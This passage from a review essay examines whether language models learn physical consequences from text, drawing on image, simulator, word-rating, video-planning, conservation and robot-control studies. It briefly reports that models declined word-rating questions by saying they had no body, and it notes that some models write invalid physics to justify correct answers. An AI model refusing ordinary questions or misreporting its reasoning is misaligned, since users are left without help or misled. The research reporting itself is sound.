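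A model needs both abilities when an unstated consequence matters later. If a robot throws a ceramic mug and someone tries to fill it ten sentences later, a model that gathers facts on demand has to find the throw and infer that the mug may no longer hold water. None of these probing studies tests this. The closest evidence on physical mechanisms comes from models' answers, not their activations. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) tested models on questions about pulley systems and found mixed support for the idea that they reason with an internal model of the pulleys. Their accuracy was better than chance in some cases, but they didn't answer consistently when the same system appeared in mirror image.

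## What pictures and simulated experience add

A model that tracks a mug's location perfectly may still not have learned that ceramic breaks. If text leaves out such facts, pictures or simulator records might supply them. In several studies that added one or the other, performance improved mostly on questions that closely resembled the added material. The reason for the gains is less clear, because most of these studies did not include a text-only model given an equal amount of equally relevant training.

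### Images in place of attribute lists

PIGLeT, the model from the 2021 experiment, received a complete list of each object's attributes, which a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have. Dagan and colleagues built a version called PIGLeT-Vis that works from images of the simulated rooms. An existing vision model picks out 100 regions of each image that may contain objects, and the network learns which regions matter for an object's name, such as "cup".

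The five set-ups compared here all trained on the same 232,625 transitions and the same 750 described transitions, so only their inputs differed. The table gives the percentage of objects with all 38 attributes right, averaged over ten training runs. The last column covers the objects and combinations removed from all the training data.

| What the model receives besides the action | All test objects | Removed cases |
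|---|---|---|
| Object names only | 21.2 | 5.3 |
| Names and attribute lists (PIGLeT) | 85.0 | 39.0 |
| Names, attribute lists and images | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Names and images (PIGLeT-Vis) | 45.5 | 7.5 |
| Names as text, and images | 47.6 | 8.9 |

The last set-up first passes the names of objects and actions through RoBERTa, so "cup" and "mug" start with similar vectors, whereas the other four use unrelated codes for object names. The last set-up still depends on the simulator's symbols, because the attribute lists serve as the correct answers during training.

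Images more than doubled the score of the model that had only names. But each image model sees a picture from before the action and one from after it. If the robot slices an apple, the second picture shows the slices, so the model may be recognising an outcome more than predicting one. The scores for single attributes fit this explanation. Images raised accuracy on distance from 51% to about 77% and on size from 74% to 87%. Accuracy on temperature stayed at about 96%, because a hot plate looks the same as a cold one. When the model also had the attribute lists, images helped most with slicing and with picking things up, which the simulator shows by placing the object in the middle of the second picture.

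The fair test of prediction would have been to give the model only the first picture, but Dagan and colleagues report no such run. Even with a picture of the outcome, a model got fewer than half of the objects right. Much of the difficulty lies in reading the scene. A picture may contain two cups at different distances, with nothing to show which one the question is about. The vision model had also never learned to detect countertops.

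The scores on the removed cases barely support the claim in the paper's abstract that combining images and text helps models generalise. Adding images to names alone raised the score by 2.2 points, a difference of one or two objects across roughly 40 transitions. Replacing codes with text added another 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Adding images to the attribute lists lowered the score by about three points. The evidence that text helps is stronger on the full test, where it added 2.1 points.

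This comparison is cleaner than the one between PIGLeT and T5 because the number of transitions is constant, but it lacks a text-only condition. A good control would replace each picture with a written description of the scene, such as "a full ceramic cup, one to two feet away". If a model given these descriptions did as well as PIGLeT-Vis, the pictures would have contributed nothing that text couldn't.

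### Simulator experience written out as text

Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Language Models Meet World Models* that models trained only on text lack robust knowledge of the physical world because they have never moved through an environment or handled objects. They turned simulator records into text and trained a language model on it, without changing the model's design.

Their records come from VirtualHome, another simulated household, and they collected them in two ways. In the first, a search program tried sequences of actions to achieve a goal, such as having a fork and a plate on the table. It earned 2 points when a step fulfilled part of the goal and lost 0.1 for every step, which discouraged pointless actions. In the second, one or more simulated people took random actions while the program logged where every object went. The language model chose none of these actions,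 so this is condition (c), learning from logged transitions.

Xiang and colleagues turned the records into four kinds of written exercise: planning a chore, naming a chore from its plan, counting the objects in a place, and listing the rooms an object passed through. They fine-tuned four text models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these exercises. The table shows results for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The plan score measures overlap with plans written by people, and the path score overlap with the true list of rooms.

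| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a chore | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| Naming a chore (% right) | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| Counting objects (% right) | 30.4 | 67.0 |
| Listing an object's path | 33.9 | 98.7 |

OpenAI's much larger ChatGPT scored 59.5 on listing paths, and the fine-tuned GPT-J beat it on 7 of the study's 11 main tasks.

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of exercises can damage a model's other abilities, so Xiang and colleagues combined two safeguards. The first, *low-rank adaptation*, freezes each original weight matrix W* and trains only a correction to it:

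W = W* + BA

B and A are thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W*. The second, *elastic weight consolidation*, penalises changes to weights that the model needs for ordinary text. The quantity that training minimises becomes

L = L_exercises + λ Σ Fᵢhᵢ²

Here hᵢ is the change to weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates the weight's importance, based on how strongly the model's error on its original training text responds to changes in that weight. A weight with a small Fᵢ can change with little penalty.

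The safeguards worked well together. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. With both safeguards, the perplexity of the smallest model, GPT-Neo, rose only from 4.12 to 4.19. It rose to 4.36 with low-rank adaptation alone and to 5.00 with the penalty alone.

It is less clear that the models learned anything general about households, because practice on one kind of question mostly didn't improve their answers to other kinds. Xiang and colleagues retrained GPT-Neo four times, leaving out a different exercise each time. With all four exercises, its score for listing paths rose from 30.8 to 85.9. Without the path exercise, it scored 29.9, no better than before training, even though the other three exercises came from the same simulator. Without the naming exercise, its accuracy at naming chores fell to 48.6%, from 69.2% before training. The exception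 was counting, which improved even without the counting exercise.

However, the fine-tuned models also improved on questions they hadn't practised, such as which object is irrelevant to making coffee. GPT-Neo and GPT-J improved on seven of eight test sets from bAbI, an older collection of short reasoning puzzles. But some of the bAbI puzzles closely resemble the training exercises. One asks where the apple was before it was in the kitchen, which a model can answer if it can list the apple's path.

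The study compares its models with the original ones, with ChatGPT, and with a GPT-J fine-tuned on the same exercises without the safeguards. It has no control model trained on the same amount of text from another source. A short program with no simulated house could generate thousands of stories in which Tom grabs an apple and walks to the living room, along with the correct answers. If training on those stories gave the same gains in counting and listing paths, VirtualHome would have contributed little to those gains. Those two exercises, much like the box task, test whether a model can keep track of objects, and none of the four exercises tests whether it can predict that a thrown mug will break.

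The models received all the experience as sentences, so the gains also show that text can convey it. The gains support Xiang and colleagues' view that ordinary training text lacks something useful, but they don't suggest that a model needs anything other than text to learn what is missing.

### Learning verbs from before-and-after pictures

In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) controlled more carefully for the amount of training. They tested whether predicting what an action does to a scene helps a network learn words. Each training example consists of a picture, a sentence describing an action, and a picture of the result. For instance, the network may see a whole banana, a sentence about slicing it, and the slices.

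The network performed three tasks with these examples. In captioning, it received both pictures and predicted the sentence. In forward simulation, it received the first picture and the sentence and predicted the second picture. In backward simulation, it received the second picture and the sentence and predicted the first picture. Its visual component had already been trained on photographs, but it started with no knowledge of language, so the study does not directly test models with text pre-training.

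Most of the results come from 488,703 artificial examples, for which a small OpenAI model suggested actions for real photographs and an AI image editor drew the outcomes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as plausible in this data depends on the generators. They also trained on 351,044 examples from real videos.

Each word's score is its *surprisal*, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the network gives to the correct word after seeing both pictures and the earlier words in the sentence. Surprisal falls by one bit when the probability doubles. All the networks in the table trained for 10,000 steps. The first column of scores covers verbs in verb-object combinations that were absent from training. The other two columns give the approximate step at which the network was halfway to its best surprisal.

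| Training mixture | Verb surprisal (bits) | Halfway on verbs | Halfway on nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | 8.53 | 500 | 490 |
| Half captioning, half forward simulation | 8.41 | 390 | 480 |
| Half captioning, half backward simulation | 8.15 | 340 | 470 |
| Half captioning, a quarter each way | 8.05 | 360 | 440 |
| One third of each | 8.61 | 500 | 450 |

With the best mixture, the correct verb was about 1.4 times as probable as with captioning alone. The advantage on verbs disappeared when captioning made up only a third of the training, so the network evidently still needed a lot of training on words.

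Ma and colleagues expected the largest benefit for *result verbs*, such as "open", "slice" and "fill", which name the change an action causes. *Manner verbs*, such as "stir" and "rub", describe how someone moves, which two still pictures can't show well. They classed "break" as a result verb and "throw" as a manner verb. On a stricter measure of speed, backward simulation cut the number of steps needed to learn result verbs from about 780 to 550, but left the number for manner verbs at about 1,000.

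These contrasts are weaker in the final scores than in the learning speeds. By the end of training, the best mixture had improved manner verbs and result verbs by nearly the same amount (0.58 and 0.63 bits). On real videos, result verbs gained more than manner verbs (0.28 bits against 0.15), but the nouns in the same sentences gained about as much as the verbs. In another version of the experiment, nouns in new combinations improved by 0.50 bits and verbs by only 0.25. The evidence that simulation helps verbs more than nouns comes mainly from how quickly the network learned each from the artificial pictures.

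The most useful part of the study tests whether the action matters or whether any extra training with pictures would help as much. For the simulation exercises, Ma and colleagues shuffled the sentences among examples that shared a first picture, so a network might see a banana, a sentence about peeling it, and a picture of slices. The pictures, the sentences and the amount of training stayed the same.

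They then replaced the second picture with the outcome of a different action and measured how much the surprisal of the correct word rose. It rose more in the networks trained on correctly matched sentences in every pairwise comparison of runs. Those networks had learned to connect words with specific outcomes, which extra pictures alone can't explain. But the benefit was about equal for manner and result verbs, which the hypothesis about result verbs doesn't predict.

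More training on words can't explain the gains either. In one version, the network learned only from the part of each example it had to predict, so the half-and-half mixtures gave it half as much training in predicting words. Backward simulation still lowered its verb surprisal on familiar combinations from 8.25 to 7.76 bits.

The study has no text-only control, because even the networks trained only on captioning received both pictures. It also tests the reverse of the mug question, since the network is given pictures of what happened and has to name the action, while the mug question gives the action and requires the outcome. Forward simulation is closer to the mug question, but on the artificial pictures it helped less than backward simulation. Ma and colleagues suggest that a network can do much of forward simulation by copying the first picture. Networks trained on backward simulation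 relied much more on the picture of the result. Replacing it with a random picture raised their verb surprisal on familiar combinations by 5.0 bits, compared with 1.8 bits after forward training.

*Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) included text-only controls in its tests of object properties. It compared three similar networks trained on the same captions, one of which was also trained on the pictures. That network correctly identified the heavier of two objects 67% of the time, while the two text-only networks scored 50% to 51%. Its leads on temperature and hardness were smaller. All of these leads may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested that network with a different method and reported results for the adjectives that gave it the best scores.

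### How people rate words

Other studies compare trained models with people to find where they differ. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses two large collections of people's ratings of words on numerical scales. Some of the scales, such as how exciting a word is, have no direct link to the senses. Others measure how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions with a part of the body such as the hand or torso.

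Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions that people had been given for rating about 4,442 words. On questions about the senses and the body, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing instead. They then checked whether a model's ratings matched individual people's ratings as closely as those people's ratings matched one another.

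| Type of scale | Number of scales | Model matched human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to senses or movement | 7 | 16 of 28 comparisons |
| Senses | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 of 20 |

Each model contributes one comparison per scale, and all six matches on senses and movement came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

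To estimate the effect of pictures, one study compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Google's Gemini with its older PaLM. The newer model in each pair had trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most on the scales that were closely related to vision in the human ratings. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% of the variation in Gemini's.

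Neither pair isolates the effect of images, because the models also differ in size, training text and later fine-tuning, and the companies keep much of this information secret. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so GPT-4 may not have needed pictures to reach that level.

These ratings measure how similar a model's concepts are to people's, not how well it predicts outcomes. The rating for "mug" and the hand measures how strongly people connect the two, but doesn't capture that mugs are brittle or that floors are hard. A model could match the average person on every scale and still predict that a thrown mug won't break, or it could predict every breakage correctly and misjudge how important smell is to people's concept of a flower.

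Two follow-up studies from 2026 make missing experience look like a less likely cause of the gap in ratings. In one, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of words, with no new pictures or other sensory data. They then compared the similarities among words in the model's ratings with those in human ratings. The correlation between the two rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training on English ratings, and to 0.58 after training on Dutch ones. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the match on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

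GPT-4o-mini may already have had much of the relevant knowledge and needed to learn how people use the scales. Or it may have learned about human experience from the ratings, as models do from labels in condition (b), text pre-training plus labelled outcomes. The transfer from Dutch to English and from the senses to movement supports the first explanation, at least in part. But training on a question-and-answer version of the task improved the ratings only a little, so what the model learned depended heavily on the format. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the model also got better at predicting what happens to dropped or thrown objects.

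Their results also count against the idea that pictures straightforwardly improve a model's ratings. GPT-4o-mini can process images, but before fine-tuning, its English ratings on the visual scale had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models on a different set of ratings. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated maximum of 0.87. When the models listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", none scored above 0.38, against a maximum of about 0.97. They produced more word associations than people do and fewer references to feelings. In Zhang and colleagues' example of the torch by the window, a model similarly failed to use knowledge it could state when asked.

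Chlapanis and colleagues also compared text-only Qwen3 models of two sizes with versions of the same sizes that process images. The text-only versions gave more human-like ratings at both sizes, with correlations of 0.70 against 0.52 for the larger pair and 0.51 against 0.46 for the smaller. This makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to pictures, though it doesn't show that pictures do harm, because the versions may differ in other parts of their training.

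## Harder physical tasks in 2026: planning, transformation and robot control

Recent tests replace written descriptions with videos and robots, and current general-purpose models perform unevenly on them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 43 out of 100 on questions about filmed manual work, where human experts scored 87. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts to carry out tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Because these models learned from images as well as text, their scores don't show what models can learn from text alone. The scores can still help identify which parts of a physical task cause trouble and whether a lack of physical knowledge is the reason.

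### Questions about filmed work

In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built Causal-Plan-Bench from videos of kitchen, factory and other work, most of them filmed from the worker's point of view. Its 1,200 questions are divided equally among 12 tasks, which fall into four groups. Executability tasks cover what must be true before an action can start, such as whether there is enough space or whether an object can be opened. Effects tasks cover how an action works and what it changes. Composition tasks cover how steps depend on one another, and robustness tasks cover repairing a faulty plan or recovering from a mishap, such as dropping something.

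The model picks one of four answers in the first two groups and writes its own answer in the other two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol grades the written answers against a checklist and awards partial credit. The overall score is the average over the 12 tasks. The table includes all the controls that received no pictures. Of these, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B are text-only models, and the others can process images.

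| Model | Input | Executability | Effects | Composition | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Planner | Full | 48.0 | 45.3 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Full | 46.3 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full | 40.7 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 38.9 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full | 39.7 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Full | 38.7 | 33.0 | 28.1 | 33.1 | 33.2 |
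| Causal Planner | No pictures | 26.7 | 25.3 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No pictures | 24.3 | 23.0 | 14.1 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No pictures | 23.3 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text-only model | 28.0 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text-only model | 23.3 | 26.7 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 17.9 |

Guessing would score 25 on the multiple-choice groups, and every model without pictures averaged between 22 and 26 on them. The wording of the questions therefore reveals almost nothing about the answers, an advantage over PIGPeN, where a word-count classifier could learn most of the task. On the written answers, the models earned some partial credit from general knowledge of how chores usually go.

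The controls don't show that text-only models are bad at predicting consequences, because Lu and colleagues removed the videos, the still frames and any data derived from them without replacing them with anything. A person who hadn't seen or read about the scene would also have to guess where an object ended up. A fair test would give the model a written description of each clip, a control that Dagan and colleagues' study of pictures also lacked.

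Even with the videos, GPT-6 Astra got only 39.7% of the questions on effects right. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew about 20% of the answers. The low scores may reflect difficulty in seeing or describing a change as much as difficulty in foreseeing it. In one of the three tasks, the model looks at a single picture and identifies what someone is handling and how the action works. In the other two, it watches a clip of the action and says what changed. The clips end at moments such as the release of an object, so they can show much of the outcome.

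Causal Planner was the only model to beat GPT-6 Astra, with an overall score of 45.28 to 43.04. Lu and colleagues made it by training the small Qwen3-VL-8B on a million questions and answers about other videos of the same kind. They take the result as evidence that specialised training on causes and effects works better than building ever-larger general models.

This comparison has the same problem as the one between PIGLeT and T5, because only one of the two models had practised this kind of question. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training questions and the first drafts of the test questions, and it graded Causal Planner both during training and in the test. The lead is also small. It is largest on effects, at 17 questions out of 300, and is one point or less on the written answers. Two other models that regraded written answers also put Causal Planner first, but that comparison did not include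 GPT-6 Astra's answers.

On three older tests of planning and physical reasoning, taken without further training, GPT-6 Astra outscored Causal Planner every time, averaging 60.8 to 57.4. Causal Planner had gained 12 points over Qwen3-VL-8B on its own benchmark, but gained only 3 to 5 points on each of these tests. Some of what it learned carried over, but much of the 12-point gain seems specific to that benchmark.

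Much of Causal Planner's training consisted of predicting the words of written explanations, which described what made each action possible and what it changed. When Lu and colleagues left these explanations out, the final score fell from 45.3 to 40.9. Although they present their results as a case against relying on word prediction, text was a good way to teach the model about specific physical events once somebody had written them down. The same was true of the simulator records that Xiang and colleagues turned into sentences.

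### What a transformation leaves unchanged

Predicting an outcome also requires knowing what stays the same. When someone pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one, the level rises but the amount of water doesn't change. Psychologists call this understanding *conservation*, and Jean Piaget made it a classic test of children's reasoning. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for 112 vision-language models, which process both pictures and text.

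ConservationBench, a test by Luo and colleagues, has 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same while its appearance changes. Someone spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, reshapes a lump of playdough or pours a liquid. Each video has a matched control with the same objects and surroundings, in which the quantity does change. The model sees 3 to 16 frames and chooses among three answers: the quantities are the same, the first is larger, or the second is larger. Luo and colleagues also varied the prompts and how they chose frames, which produced 23,040 trials from the 384 videos.

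The next table compares the models, in percent correct, with two strategies that don't require watching the videos.

| | Quantity stays the same | Quantity changes | Average | Both videos of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "the same" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Models | 40–80 for most | 10–40 for most | 20–69 for all | Under 10 for 82 of 112 |

Six people who answered a sample of the questions got 98.35% right. Most models averaged only slightly above 33%, which is less than they would have scored by always answering "the same". Models that did well when the quantity stayed the same tended to do badly when it changed (a correlation of −0.51), so a test with only the classic videos would have made many of them look competent.

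Luo and colleagues concluded from further controls that the models lean towards "the same" because of what they learned from text. When both kinds of video counted equally, the models did worse with the actual visual content. Adding frames, changing the prompts and having people choose the frames did not help.

The models used the video poorly, but the result may reflect fairly well on what they learned from text. Pouring a liquid or spreading out coins normally leaves the amount unchanged. Gordon and Van Durme expected such facts to be rare in writing, yet the models seem to have learned the general rule and to apply it even when the video shows an exception. This pattern could instead come from a tendency to agree with whatever is asked, because "the same" is the only answer to the coin questions that begins with "Yes".

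The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the latest models share this weakness. A written version stating that some of the water spilled would test whether the models lack the concept of conservation or only fail to see when it doesn't apply.

### Correct answers with impossible physics

A model can also choose the right answer while describing events that couldn't have happened. To find such cases, *World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) had seven vision-language models write out the initial state, the change, the resulting state and the answer for each problem. For a block on a slope, the change might be "the block accelerates down the incline". A program then checked whether the initial state matched the picture, whether the change obeyed the relevant physical law, and whether the answer followed from the rest.

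The main set has 200 artificial problems from 17 areas of introductory physics, including collisions, pulleys, floating objects and electric circuits. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most correct answers (76%), but 18% of those relied on invalid physics, so it got both the answer and the physics right on about 62% of the problems. For the weakest models, up to 42% of correct answers relied on invalid physics.

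As Bourigault acknowledges, these figures don't show how a model reached its answer. A model may work out the answer in one way and then write a faulty account. The checking program also makes mistakes. Compared with human judgements of 400 of the models' accounts, its F1 was 0.82 for initial states and 0.78 for changes, so some of the errors it reported are probably valid physics. Still, a wrong account would mislead a person or robot that relied on it, however the model reached its answer.

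Bourigault also measured how much the models improved when given parts of the correct account in writing. This helps separate trouble reading a picture from trouble predicting a change. The table gives the difference in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | With the correct initial state | With the correct change as well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +16 | a further +30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +8 | a further +20 |
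| GPT-4o | +2 | a further +19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −7 | a further +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −9 | a further −13 |

A correct description of the scene hardly helped GPT-4o, but telling it what would change helped a lot, so poor vision can't explain most of its errors. This is evidence that at least some models trained on both text and images are weak at predicting physical changes, even when given the starting conditions.

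The two strongest models don't fit this pattern. Correct information should not make a model worse at physics, so their negative figures suggest that the format interfered. Bourigault suggests that it disrupted the models' own way of checking a scene for consistency, and advises caution in using this method on strong models. The two models' results give no evidence that predicting the change is what limits them.

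### Controlling a humanoid robot

To control a robot, a model has to choose an action and make a body carry it out, as well as predict what will happen. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, controlling the robot by writing and running programs.

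Each model first had five practice episodes per task, each in a different scene, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files. The model saw the scene through the robot's camera. It worked as a coding agent, running some code, reading the result and then choosing what to run next, so it could respond to the effects of its last action.

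GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model also reached the goal in every walking episode without disturbing a package. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes of the other six tasks: chess, moving a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants, loading a dishwasher and loading a washing machine.

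The last two tasks were by far the hardest. In 90 dishwasher episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

These failures are more likely to come from trouble grasping and placing things than from ignorance of consequences, since any of these models could surely say that a shirt will be in the drum if someone puts it there. Anthropic found that models' success with robots depends heavily on how they are connected to the robot. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

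The successes are equally hard to credit to prediction alone, because a model that can see the result of each action doesn't need to predict it accurately. It can try a grasp, notice that it missed and adjust. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes the effect of removing such feedback on another simulated test, RoboColiseum. When researchers removed the feedback on how far each movement had deviated from the plan, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. When they removed the record of earlier actions, the model put a block into a box in two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures, it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

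The same report describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When prompted to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. 新智元 concludes that the models lack physical common sense, but a model of this kind has almost certainly learned from text what pot handles are for. It seems more likely that it failed to use this knowledge until prompted, as GPT-3.5-turbo did with the torch by the open window.

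Some robot tasks do depend on foreseeing an indirect effect. In Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF, a real two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. One task is to pull a towel to bring a soft toy within reach, and another is to tilt a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. In both, the robot acts on one object to affect another, as with the cup under the tap in the text game. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts over the whole test, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% two months later.

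### What robot control can say about text

OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra for its skill at using computers, not as a robot model. The following week, an OpenAI employee showed that it could paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm after five iterations, according to Williams's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026). In Huh, Gu and colleagues' *HomeBody* (2026), the model guided a real Unitree G1 robot around a kitchen it had never seen, using a library of ready-made movements and no training specific to that room. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November general-purpose language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems, although most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

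This is good evidence that general training carries over to physical tasks, and it counts against the view that a model must learn through a body before it can act usefully in the world. The evidence doesn't show how much of the ability came from text, because OpenAI doesn't fully disclose its training data, so outsiders can't rule out robot recordings or simulator data. In the humanoid test, the models also learned from their own actions during practice, which is condition (d), except that they stored what they learned in notes and code rather than in their weights.

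The failures also don't show that learning from text is the cause. Models trained on enormous numbers of pictures still misjudge whether an amount of water has changed, so adding images to the training data evidently doesn't fix every weakness that people attribute to learning from text.

Robot tests could be more informative if they recorded, before each action, what a model expected to happen. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks and found that 113 score whether a system completes its task, 43 score the quality of its predictions, and only four turn predictions into actions and score the result. On the first 113, a robot that put a mug down gently because it predicted that the mug would otherwise break would get the same score as one that did so by chance.
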